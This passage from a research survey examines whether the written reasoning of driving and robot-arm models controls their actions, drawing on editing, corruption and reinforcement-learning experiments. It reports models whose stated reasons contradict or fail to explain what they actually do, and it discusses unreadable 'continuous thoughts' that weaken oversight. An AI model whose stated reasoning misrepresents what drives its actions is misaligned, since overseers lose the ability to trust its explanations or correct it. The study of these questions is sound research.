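NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on recordings of real roads, but CARLA's images are computer-generated. If Alpamayo interprets these less well than real images, its path will depend more on the text than it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits, but expect their directions to be the same on real roads. This caveat doesn't apply to ORION, whose training data came from CARLA.

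Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 on the kind of recordings Alpamayo was built for. Changing the stated decision moved the model's path by 0.475–0.639 m more than paraphrasing it did. That is 14–19% of the shift caused by blanking the cameras, so the text affects the path on real roads too, but much less than the images do.

Deleting the text moved the path only 0.005 m more than paraphrasing it did. The other inputs apparently produced much the same path without any written reason, and the content of the text mattered mainly when it conflicted with them. An auditor reading the model's own, unedited reason would therefore see text that can affect the steering but usually isn't needed to produce the path.

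Stated directions were also unreliable. When Alpamayo 1.5's written reason included a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. This figure may understate how often the path followed the stated direction, because the published examples of its reasons describe small nudges around obstacles, and a bend in the road could easily shift the path's endpoint more than a nudge does. In another example, however, removing an object from the images changed the written decision from a nudge right to a nudge left, while the path stayed about the same.

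Chembu and colleagues report a conflicting result. They inserted five incompatible reasons, ranging from emergency braking to aggressive acceleration, and Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change. This test covered only one scene. The reasons also had no effect when the researchers hid both the images and the record of the car's motion, so the inserted text may not have been reaching the path generator properly.

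### Planning without reasons or images

Editing tests show how a trained model uses its text, but Song and colleagues asked whether a model needs to learn to write reasons at all. Their dataset, DriveMind, contains about 50,000 samples from recorded real-world driving. It keeps the inputs in separate blocks, so the researchers could leave out one block at a time and train a new model on the rest.

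They tested each model on 2,800 scenes and gave it two scores, each from 0 to 100. The first compares the planned path with the recorded human drive. The second rates how the car drives when it follows the model's plans in a simulation where other road users repeat their recorded movements. The figures below are for a three-second horizon.

| What the model had | Score against recorded drive | Score in simulation | Collision rate (%) |
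|---|---|---|---|
| Everything: images, reasoning, motion data and navigation | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55 |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45 |
| No record of past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09 |
| No past motion or current state | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27 |
| No past motion, current state or navigation | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58 |

Leaving out the reasoning barely changed either score, though the collision rate rose slightly. Performance dropped far more without the car's own motion data. Past motion accounted for about 10 points of the first score, and the current state, such as speed, accounted for another 25. Navigation added only three.

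The models trained without motion data still had the images and still wrote their reasons, but neither made up for what was missing.

Song and colleagues also changed the trained model's inputs. Replacing the images with images of a contradictory scene left the two scores at 92.36 and 92.27. Replacing the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene left them at 92.39 and 92.17.

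An unchanged score doesn't prove the path stayed the same, because different paths can score equally well. Their more direct test used a version trained further with reinforcement learning. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and left the images unchanged. The planned manoeuvre also reversed, but in every case they inspected, the written reasoning still argued correctly for the original direction.

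Giving the model a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of its forward speed moved the end of its path by 5.89 m on average, more than twice as far as the false speed would have carried the car.

These results are strong evidence that the model learned to continue its recent motion, but weaker evidence about what written reasoning could contribute in general. A model that received no images scored above 92, so most of the test scenes can't have required noticing anything on the road. When continuing is almost always right, training does little to make a model use its written reasoning, but the scenes that matter most for safety are those where continuing is wrong.

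### Seeing an obstacle and failing to brake

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated scenes to test Alpamayo 1.5. The scenes in each pair were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A failure to brake could mean that the network had not registered the obstacle, that it could not produce a braking path, or that it could do both but failed to connect them.

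To test whether the network's image features contained information about the obstacle, they trained a linear classifier on those features. It distinguished scenes with an obstacle from empty ones with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.998. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the space the obstacle occupied, and 65.0% did so at a set of new locations.

To test whether the information affected the action, they compared

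P(A | scene with obstacle, speed history) with P(A | same scene without obstacle, same speed history)

where A is the planned path. An obstacle can be perfectly readable from the network's features while these two distributions hardly differ. Concept bottlenecks raised the same problem, since the information in a set of scores does not show what the label head uses.

The car slowed down for obstacles, but too little or too late. In one set of simulations, the vehicle ahead stopped. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid a collision, it slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the vehicle in 13. In Nguyen and colleagues' obstacle tests, by contrast, the unedited model always stopped. The two groups used different simulated scenes, and neither result shows how often the model would crash on a real road.

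Speed history had the greatest influence on how far the car planned to travel. In 120 recordings of real driving, removing it changed the planned motion along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the written reasoning had the smallest effect. The images mattered much more for sideways motion.

Cercola and colleagues also report that, across 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated with speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the object (0.009). This is weaker evidence, because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb that the car had no need to brake for.

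Another experiment kept a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead but turned it sideways across the lane. The share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance increased by 0.41 m. However, with the vehicle that close, most plans already came nearly to a stop before it was turned, so the text had little room to shorten them further. Turning the vehicle also changed the images as well as the written reasons.

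Finally, the researchers tested whether the model could brake properly. Without changing the network's weights, they added a correction at each step of refining the noise into a path, pushing the path towards stopping before the obstacle. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths entering its space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new locations. In the 24 scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none.

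A small additional network could also estimate the obstacle's position from Alpamayo's own image features. With that estimate, the share at the new locations fell to 11.7%. The model therefore had nearly all the information it needed and could produce a safe path, but its planner had not learned to use that information to do so. The estimates did not carry over to a second simulator with more realistic images, and even after retraining on those images, the small network could not reliably distinguish stopped vehicles from moving ones.

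Senna, which outputs a driving decision in words, has the same problem as Alpamayo. It often mentioned the stopped vehicle in its text, but it chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not the vehicle was there.

### When explanations and paths change together

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, studied the earlier Alpamayo R1 and found what looks like a much closer connection between the written explanation and the path. They degraded the images from 1,996 recorded scenes in eight ways, using noise, fog and changes in brightness, then checked whether the explanation changed and how far the path moved.

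The explanation stayed exactly the same in 10,525 cases, and the path deviated by 4.13 m on average. It changed in the other 5,443 cases, where the average deviation was 21.82 m, 5.3 times as much. These figures combine the differences at all 64 points of the path, so dividing by √64 = 8 gives a typical difference per point of about 0.5 m in the first group and 2.7 m in the second.

This pattern would appear even if the text had no effect on the path. For example, if noise hides the car ahead, the model may stop mentioning it and stop slowing down for it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept that the relationship is correlational, and that the text and path may both depend on the same earlier processing without either controlling the other.

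The strength of the noise cannot fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared within each type of degradation, with ratios from 2.7 to 13.5. But the scenes also differ, and where two manoeuvres are almost equally reasonable, a slight change in the images could change both the text and the path.

Random numbers may also have affected the results. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, but a longer or shorter explanation can use a different number of random draws. The path generator would then start from different noise, which could change the path regardless of what the text meant. To isolate the text's effect, they would have had to insert the changed explanation while keeping the original images and the same starting noise.

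Their one intervention stopped the model from writing more than a single token. The average distance from the recorded human path rose from 2.01 to 2.31 m on clean images, and also rose under all eight types of degradation. Writing something therefore seems to help this model. As the researchers acknowledge, the test removes the computation involved in writing as well as the content, so the benefit may not come from the stated reason. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) separates functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decided, and this test is evidence only for functional reasoning.

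A changed explanation can still be a useful warning that the path has changed. Under mild noise, it caught 78.7% of the cases in which the path deviated by more than 5 m on the combined measure, with false alarms in 4.1% of the remaining cases. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63.3%, and the false alarm rate rose to 27.1%. This warning can work even if the text doesn't control the path, but it requires an explanation generated from clean images for comparison, and a car in fog has no clean images.

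### The tradeoff between faithful and robust designs

Making the written reason more useful for control also makes its errors more dangerous. Suppose that in 5 of every 100 scenes the reason is wrong but the images alone would have led to a safe path. A planner that follows the text in 90% of such conflicts will choose a bad path in an average of 4.5 of those 5 scenes, compared with 0.5 for a planner that follows it in 10%. But if an operator notices an error and types in a correction, the first planner will follow the correction 90% of the time and the second only 10%.

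Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's text affected its driving, for better or worse. On an empty suburban route, the text described speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and the car got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced these reasons with a text in favour of accelerating, the car completed the route every time. But a false text also made the car hit a pedestrian. ORION described nonexistent objects far more often, but the meaning of its text did not affect its planner. The car was therefore protected from its own false text, but the text was useless as an explanation of its driving.

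Alpamayo 1.5's planner followed the text over the images when a pedestrian was at the edge of the view, but not when a car filled the lane. This may not be a sensible compromise, because the model writes its reasons from the same images. The text is more likely to be wrong when an obstacle is hard to see, which is also when the planner seems most likely to follow it. Readers also cannot tell from the wording when the text is unreliable. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo R1 described the lane as clear with the same confidence whether the images were clean or badly degraded.

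Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking the text for invented objects before it reaches the path generator, or limiting its influence on decisions that affect safety. Cercola and colleagues' braking correction is one way to limit that influence, because it can stop the car whatever the written reason is. But it also adds a side channel. After an emergency stop, the text might still describe a clear road, so an investigator would have to look at the correction to find out why the car braked.

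A designer could also let the text add braking but never cancel braking based on the images. That rule would have protected the pedestrian at the kerb, but it would not have helped the car on the suburban route, which stood still because its text described animals that weren't there.

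## Robot arms that write a plan before moving

A car can often just keep doing what it was doing, but a robot arm facing a bowl, a wine bottle and a stove may have no way to tell from the scene what it should do. There is therefore more room for words to control what a robot arm does than what a car does.

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found early evidence that a robot's decisions can depend on the reasons it states. They trained a robot policy to reason in text before acting. On three of the hardest tasks, including picking up an object that wasn't yellow, the policy succeeded 32% of the time by itself. In a second round, an operator could interrupt each attempt once to give feedback in ordinary language, which ChatGPT used to rewrite the policy's reasoning, and success rose to 80%.

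The operator watching the robot could point out things it had missed. The experiment therefore shows that good advice can influence the robot's actions, but not how much the policy relies on its own reasoning without help.

Two groups have since edited the reasoning text of another policy, DeepThinkVLA, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* concludes that editing this text changes how the robot moves. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) corrected many of the errors in the text and found that the robot succeeded no more often.

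*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that writes a short text and then produces the next ten steps of movement all at once. Each step consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The network computes them from the camera images, a person's written instruction and its own written reasoning, so the reasoning is only one of three inputs that can influence the movement.

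### Swapping object names

Both groups used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites of ten. In the LIBERO-Goal suite, all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the images fit any of them and only the language instruction specifies which one the robot should do.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* replaces every object name in a text with a different one, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The table gives the success rate in percent over 600 attempts per combination of texts.

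| | Correct reasoning | Corrupted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 97.3 | 76.5 |
| Corrupted instruction | 59.3 | 11.5 |

When both texts were corrupted, the policy had written its reasoning from the corrupted instruction. To restore correct reasoning, the researchers ran the policy separately on the current image and the correct instruction, kept the text it wrote and discarded the movements. They then inserted this text alongside the corrupted instruction. The policy could now get the name of the right object only from the inserted text when choosing its movements, and success rose by 47.8 points.

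Success rates rose on all ten tasks, by widely varying amounts. The rate rose from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the reasoning, not the instruction, determines which object the policy acts on. They predicted that with correct reasoning and a corrupted instruction, the success rate would be within 5–15 points of normal. It was 38.0 points below normal, so the prediction failed. Some of that gap may come from the difficulty of acting on two contradictory texts, but the instruction probably also has its own influence. Corrupting the instruction lowered success by 38.0 points when the reasoning was correct and by 65.0 when the reasoning was also corrupted. Corrupting the reasoning lowered success by 20.8 points when the instruction was correct and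 by 47.8 when the instruction was also corrupted. Ten tasks are too few to determine reliably which text has more influence.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* sets a stricter standard for faithful reasoning. If somebody overwrites a stated decision, the action has to change accordingly, and the input must not be able to restore the original choice by another route. DeepThinkVLA doesn't meet that standard, because the instruction can still make the robot depart from its stated reasoning.

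These success rates count only the original task, so they don't show what the robot did when it failed. The researchers looked at five attempts in which the instruction to turn on the stove was correct but the reasoning was corrupted. In two of them, the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot acted on it and failed. In one of those two, the reasoning ended with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." In the other three attempts, the reasoning named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove as instructed. Five attempts at one task are limited evidence, but they suggest that false text does the most harm when the robot can act on it.

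In an earlier set of runs, the researchers had corrupted the reasoning in all four suites and left the instruction intact.

| Suite | What language has to settle | Success lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which of ten goals to pursue in one scene | 19.3 |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to put on the plate | 6.2 |
| Long | Little, because the scene mostly fixes the task | 4.7 |
| Object | Which item to put in the basket | 3.2 |

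The figure for Goal differs slightly from the 20.8 points above because the researchers later rebuilt the simulation software. Each of the ten Object tasks has its own scene, so a policy trained on them could use the scene to determine which item to pick up. This could explain why the loss for Object is small even though language has to name the item.

### Correcting the reasoning as the policy writes it

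Karnik and colleagues tried to make DeepThinkVLA's reasoning more accurate. They trained a separate network to look at the images and the unfinished text, and to estimate the chance that the finished text would be correct. Claude Opus 5 judged which texts were correct. When the estimate falls below a threshold, their method, TRUST, changes the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β · score)

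The score is the estimated log-odds that the text will be correct if that token comes next, and β is 10 for the robot. Suppose the policy gives "holding" a probability of 0.8 and "approaching" 0.2, and the network scores "approaching" 0.3 higher. This multiplies the relative weight of "approaching" by e^(10 × 0.3), or about 20, which raises its probability to 0.83 without changing the policy itself.

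The method improved the claims that matter most for movement. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 90.2% for claims about whether the robot was holding something, and from 68.8% to 85.9% for statements of what to do next. It hardly changed for claims about positions and object names.

Karnik and colleagues then measured task success on LIBERO-Plus, which adds changes in lighting, texture and distracting objects. Over 1,509 attempts, the success rate went from 78.9% without the corrections to 78.3% with them. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 1.0, so the experiment was large enough to detect a modest improvement.

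They also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the text. About 81% of the texts included an intention to grasp or release something. Over the next ten steps, the gripper moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of these cases, moved in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 mm in the remaining 76.1%. With corrected reasoning, it moved in the stated direction in 14.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 10.4%.

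The large share without movement is weak evidence against the text. An arm still moving toward the bowl it plans to grasp does not need to close its gripper yet. The contradictions are more worrying, although a keyword search can misclassify them. Karnik and colleagues say the release category includes intentions to "open", and a robot that plans to open a drawer may need to close its gripper on the handle.

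Finally, they replaced the reasoning outright in 100 attempts.

| Text the robot acted on | Success (%) | Gripper commands that differed from the original run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86 | 0 |
| Correct reasoning | 89 | 19.1 |
| Claims about the grasp reversed | 87 | 26.7 |
| Object names changed | 87 | 25.8 |
| Claims about positions reversed | 88 | 24.2 |
| Chosen action reversed | 91 | 18.8 |
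| Gibberish | 90 | 22.2 |
| No text | 91 | 18.6 |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, and none of the edits detectably changed how close the gripper came to its target. The text did affect the movements, but reversing the chosen action changed fewer gripper commands than gibberish did. This resembles the behavior of ORION, the driving model that reacted to words but not to their meaning. The last column may overstate the effect, because an arm that starts closing its gripper slightly earlier or later will count as different from the original run even if it does the same thing.

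### The same correction in a driving model

Karnik and colleagues also applied their method to Alpamayo 1.5. The share of reasons that Claude judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, on a sample of 100 scenes, the share rose less, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

In one scene, correcting the model's stated reason changed how the car drove. The model had written that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, but the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow. When the researchers supplied a reason for stopping that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed down. The average distance between the model's best planned path and the recorded drive fell from 8.83 to 2.02 m.

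They then simulated 888 clips and looked separately at 300 hard ones, in which the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded drive. On the hard clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32 (15.33% to 10.67%). On the full set they fell from 144 to 136, so on the other 588 clips they rose from 98 to 104. Corrected reasoning therefore helped where the model drove badly, but there is no sign that it made the rest of the driving safer.

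The hard clips were chosen because the uncorrected model did badly on them, so any second attempt could look better by chance. But when a comparison method used the same scoring network to choose the best of four complete texts, the collision rate on those clips stayed at 15.33%. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reduction. The comparison method also raised the share of correct reasons to 85.9%, so more accurate reasoning didn't automatically prevent collisions.

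The kind of correction may have mattered more than the number of correct texts. Under TRUST, statements about braking on the hard clips rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed the car lost after them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second, so the speed lost per statement increased by about a quarter. Because the method changed only the text, the change in driving is good evidence that the text influences the car, even if some of the benefit came from more frequent warnings rather than more accurate ones.

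Alpamayo's text is still an unreliable guide to its driving in unusual situations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* describes a test in which an image generator added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but both were appropriate together, for the right reason, in only 4.6%. In one scene it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing. The model had not been trained on generated images, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it would miss real hazards.

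### When the text has something to add

The two DeepThinkVLA studies would be consistent if text controlled the action only when it supplied information missing from the other inputs. In the LIBERO-Goal test, the instruction was corrupted, so the correct name of the object appeared only in the inserted reasoning, and that reasoning had a large effect. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, and the images already showed whether the gripper was holding anything, so a corrected sentence about the grasp added no new information.

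Other robot experiments suggest that language adds little when the scene makes the task clear. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded at 44.6% of attempts on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found that policies often repeat familiar movements regardless of the instruction. These results concern instructions, but a policy that hardly depends on its instruction is unlikely to depend on reasoning derived from it.

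However, this explanation can't account for one of the main results in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. When the instruction was correct, the reasoning added no essential information, yet corrupting it lowered success by 20.8 points. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern on LIBERO-Goal, where blanking out the reasoning lowered success only from 96.8% to 96.0%, but replacing it with random text lowered it to 60.2%. So bad reasoning can harm a robot's performance even when the robot can manage without reasoning. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policy uses coherent text when it has some and otherwise falls back on what it learned to do from the images.

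The driving result doesn't fit the explanation either, because the yellow arrow was already visible in the camera images. The corrected text gave the path generator information it had failed to extract from them. A better version of the explanation is that text can help when it supplies information the action stage has not already obtained from its other inputs. Text can do harm in more cases, whenever the scene allows several actions and the text indicates the wrong one.

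This version is harder to test, because a list of a network's inputs doesn't show what the network has obtained from them. Running the policy without any reasoning gives an estimate. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 91% of Karnik and colleagues' 100 attempts without text, which left little for correct text to improve. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* acknowledges that it lacks this control for the corrupted instruction. Success near 11.5% without any reasoning would mean that the inserted text had supplied the goal, while success near 59.3% would mean that most of the benefit had come from removing false reasoning.

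### Other differences between the experiments

The choice of tasks explains a large part of the disagreement. Only about a quarter of the 1,509 LIBERO-Plus attempts came from the Goal suite. Weighting each suite's loss from corrupted object names by its share of those attempts gives an average loss of 8.5 points, much less than the 20.8 on Goal alone. If the 100 attempts had a similar mix of suites, we would expect changing their object names to cause a loss of 8.5 points.

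With only 100 attempts, a loss of 8.5 points would be easy to miss. It lies a little outside Karnik and colleagues' 95% interval for changed object names, which runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. Their edits may also have been milder, or the altered scenes may have made a difference. Sample size can't explain why correcting the reasoning failed to help, because that result comes from all 1,509 attempts.

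The results for nonsense text are harder to reconcile. Yin and colleagues' random text lowered average success across all four suites from 96.8% to 85.1%. Success was 4 points higher with Karnik and colleagues' gibberish, and their interval excludes any loss greater than 1 point. The mix of suites is unlikely to explain the difference, since Yin and colleagues' average covers all four. The two groups may have used different kinds of nonsense or inserted it differently. In either case, the result would depend on details unrelated to the content of the reasoning.

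The way text was inserted also weakens the object-name experiment. The inserted reasoning had two copies of the markers for the start and end of reasoning, while the policy's own reasoning had one. In a single check, reinserting the policy's own text this way changed the first movement by up to 0.024, about a quarter of the largest position change in that movement. Nguyen and colleagues' equivalent check on driving models found no change.

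Extra markers don't name an object, so they can't explain why correct reasoning moved the robot towards the right goal, but they could have made the effect look larger or smaller than it was. Karnik and colleagues' main result doesn't have this problem because their method corrects the text as the policy generates it.

Correcting text and corrupting it are also different tests. A correction can only help an attempt that would have failed because of a mistake in the reasoning. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 79% of attempts even though almost a third of its claims about the grasp were wrong, so it must often have ignored such mistakes already. The object-name experiment, by contrast, inserted a false name whenever the policy wrote its reasoning, and in LIBERO-Goal some of those names referred to objects the robot could pick up.

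The evidence suggests that DeepThinkVLA's text can determine which object the robot acts on when the scene allows several choices and the instruction is wrong. There is no good evidence that the text controls how or when the gripper moves. An operator could edit the text to redirect the robot to another object, but shouldn't expect to prevent a bad grasp that way.

### One sentence for many movements

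Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that written reasoning is too coarse for motor control, because one step of reasoning covers many successive groups of movements and is only weakly connected to the movement needed now. For example, "pick up the bowl" can still apply while the arm reaches across the table, turns, descends and closes its gripper.

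An attempt in LIBERO-Goal can last 300 steps, and DeepThinkVLA writes a new text every ten steps, for up to 30 texts. If the task has three stages of equal length, each stage spans ten texts and the 700 numbers that control the arm during that stage. Rewriting the text every ten steps doesn't help much if it only repeats a description of the whole stage, such as "pick up the bowl".

Words also describe geometry poorly. "Pick up the bowl" is the same sentence whether the gripper is 30 cm from the bowl or already touching the rim, so the action stage also needs the camera images, as a car's planner does to steer round a bend. Those images often contain the information in the sentence, so training does little to make the robot depend on the sentence.

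The difference in time scale may also help explain why corrections worked better in the car. A car can begin to slow as soon as the text calls for braking, and Karnik and colleagues looked for a drop in speed within about a second. A robot arm may need several rounds of movement to carry out an intention to grasp, and by then the policy has received new images and written new reasoning.

One response is to make the text more detailed. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) argues that reasoning should link the task to particular objects, divide it into smaller steps and express those steps as short movements. That would give the text more influence over the next movement, but a person supervising the robot would have to read many small motor commands instead of a plan.

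Wu and colleagues replace words with lists of numbers, which they call continuous thoughts. For each stretch of 16 steps, their policy produces up to two thoughts, encodes each as 128 numbers, and uses them to compute the movements. During training, a slowly updated copy of the network must also predict the right movements from the same thoughts. This is meant to make the thoughts useful to a network other than the one that produced them.

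This improved performance most when the robot had to adapt. On LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of the benchmark, success rose from 26.8% with the existing policy π0.5 to 39.3% when objects had changed places, and from 24.8% to 37.1% when the task itself had changed. On two real robots, the average success rate for the stages of a task rose by 40.4% and 26.3%.

These gains are a good argument for continuous representations in robot control, but such representations make oversight harder because a person can't read 128 numbers or type in a correction. Wu and colleagues describe the thoughts as verifiable because another network can use them, but in their experiments that network is a copy of the first and could share an encoding that others can't interpret. Viteri and colleagues had GPT-2 read another model's reasoning, which was much better evidence that the words carried their ordinary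 meaning. The action stage also still receives the images and the instruction, so even this design is a soft bottleneck.

A robot can also keep the written plan and check its movements against it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do What You Say* that a robot can write a correct plan and then fail to carry it out, especially in unfamiliar situations. Their method compares several candidate movements and selects one that follows the plan. The plan then constrains the robot even if the network that proposed the movements ignored it. But if the plan is wrong, the method would now select the wrong movement, and the check can't help if no candidate follows the plan.

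## What reinforcement learning does to the link between reasons and actions

A policy that learns by imitation copies recorded reasons and movements. In reinforcement learning, a policy attempts a task, the trainer scores the result, and training makes whatever the policy did in successful attempts more likely. An outcome reward, which depends only on whether the task succeeded, could tie reasons to actions by reinforcing reasons that lead to good actions and eliminating useless ones. Whether it does depends on how training divides the credit for a success between the text and the action.

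### What the reward pays for

Write R for the reward. The policy writes the text T with probability π(T|X), then chooses the action A with probability π(A|X,T). Training moves the network's weights in the direction that raises the average reward:

E[ R · ( ∇log π(T|X) + ∇log π(A|X,T) ) ]

∇ stands for the change in the weights that most increases the quantity after it. The first term makes texts that came before a success more likely. The second makes successful actions more likely, given the input and the text. The same R multiplies both terms, and nothing in the formula specifically rewards making the action depend on the text.

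If the action stage ignores the text, the reward doesn't depend on which text the policy wrote. The first term then averages to zero, because the probabilities of all possible texts must sum to 1 and cannot all rise together. Success therefore doesn't push the text in any consistent direction. The text can still stay fluent and plausible throughout training if training constrains it in other ways. Yin and colleagues, for example, add a small reward for correct formatting and a penalty for moving away from the policy learned by imitation.

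A simple model shows how strongly the reward favours using the text. Suppose the action stage follows the text in a share w of cases and otherwise decides from the input alone. Following the text succeeds with probability q, and using only the input succeeds with probability s. The average reward is

s + w(q − s)

so the pressure to raise w is q − s. If the text is always right and the input alone already earns 95% of the reward, the pressure is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If the input alone earns 50%, it is 0.50, ten times as much. When the text is right only 90% of the time, the figures become −0.05 and 0.40. In the easy task, the reward now favours ignoring the text.

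The value of s changes during training because the second term also teaches the policy to act well from the input alone. If s rises from 0.50 to 0.95, the pressure to use a perfect text falls from 0.50 to 0.05 while the policy's success rate climbs. A designer watching only the success rate would see steady improvement and miss the drop in pressure.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which weakens the signal further on easy tasks. The policy attempts each task several times, and GRPO replaces R with the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an attempt gets the same value. If all the attempts succeed, every value is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. With eight independent attempts at a 95% success rate, all eight succeed in 0.95⁸ = 66% of groups. At a 50% success rate,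 all eight have the same result less than 1% of the time.

With a hard bottleneck, as in the Markovian training of Viteri and colleagues, the second term is ∇log π(A|T), so the model can only guess without the text T. With a soft bottleneck, outcome rewards could strengthen or weaken the link between reasons and actions, depending on how well the model can do from the input alone.

### A robot policy before and after reward training

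Yin and colleagues argue that their robot policy, DeepThinkVLA, began to use its written reasoning only after training with outcome rewards. They first trained the policy by imitation, then with a reward for completing the task. To test their claim, they changed the simulated robot's joint limits so that the same plan required different movements. They also ran the policy with its reasoning masked, replacing the words with placeholders. The table gives success rates in percent and includes π0-FAST, the reasoning-free policy they started from, for comparison.

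| Policy | Normal dynamics | Changed dynamics | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, no reasoning | 85.5 | 53.9 | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA after imitation | 96.8 | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| The same, reasoning masked | 96.4 | 60.5 | 35.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA after reward training | 97.0 | 72.6 | 24.4 |
| The same, reasoning masked | 96.5 | 68.8 | 27.7 |

After imitation alone, the policy lost 32.0 points, almost the same as the 31.6 points lost by the policy without reasoning. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned by imitation does not affect how well the policy adapts to the change. After reward training, the policy lost only 24.4 points, or 27.7 with its reasoning masked, which they take as a sign that the reward had made the reasoning relevant to the robot's actions.

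The masked results from before reward training undercut that reading. Under changed dynamics, masking the reasoning lowered success by 4.3 points before reward training (64.8 to 60.5) and by 3.8 points after it (72.6 to 68.8), so the reasoning helped the robot about as much before as after. Reward training raised success by 7.8 points with the reasoning in place and by 8.3 points with it masked, which means that nearly all of the improvement bypassed the written reasoning.

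Another of their comparisons supports the same conclusion. They trained a version with the same architecture that never wrote reasoning. On the standard tasks, it succeeded 92.7% of the time after imitation and 93.8% after reward training, while the version with reasoning did 4.1 and 3.2 points better. Success rates this close to 100% leave little room for a gap to grow, so the small decline means little. But this policy clearly benefited from learning to write reasons, and most of that benefit was there before reward training.

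These results measure only whether the reasoning helps, so they don't conflict with the later editing experiments on DeepThinkVLA, in which a false object name could send the arm to the wrong object.

### Two versions of Alpamayo

The Alpamayo driving models are better evidence that rewards can strengthen the link. Nguyen and colleagues inserted the same kinds of false reasons into Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Both models' planned paths changed, but the effects were three to five times weaker in R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA used to make Alpamayo 1.5's words and actions more consistent.

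However, Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger underlying vision-language model and learned from more data. Either could have made it better at interpreting a sentence about a pedestrian. To isolate the effect of the reward, NVIDIA would have to run the editing test on Alpamayo 1.5 just before and after the reinforcement learning stage.

This reward also differs from an outcome reward because it increases when text and action agree. A model can increase it by changing its path to follow the text, or by changing its text to describe the path it would have taken anyway. Only the first change gives an operator more control. Agreement rates don't show which change occurred, and in this case they don't rise consistently. In Nguyen and colleagues' scenes, Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed with its action slightly more often than R1's at more than 20 m from the obstacle or signal (90% against 86% on average)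 and at less than 10 m (73% against 70%), but less often in between (67% against 76%). These mixed differences don't reveal that Alpamayo 1.5 responds several times more strongly to edits than R1 does.

### Answers that contradict the reasoning

A contradiction between a model's written reasoning and its answer is good evidence that the answer came from somewhere else, though agreement doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tracked these contradictions during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, on about 47,000 counting and spatial-relations questions, and added about 2,100 geometry problems in some runs. A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1. Another language model periodically checked whether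 the conclusion in the reasoning matched the final answer.

Accuracy on five benchmarks rose during training, but answers often became less consistent with the reasoning, even on ordinary questions with no misleading text. Zhao and colleagues also found that results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes more than between training datasets. The drop in consistency is therefore more reliable than any comparison between their datasets. The judging seems dependable, since three judge models all agreed in 89–94% of cases.

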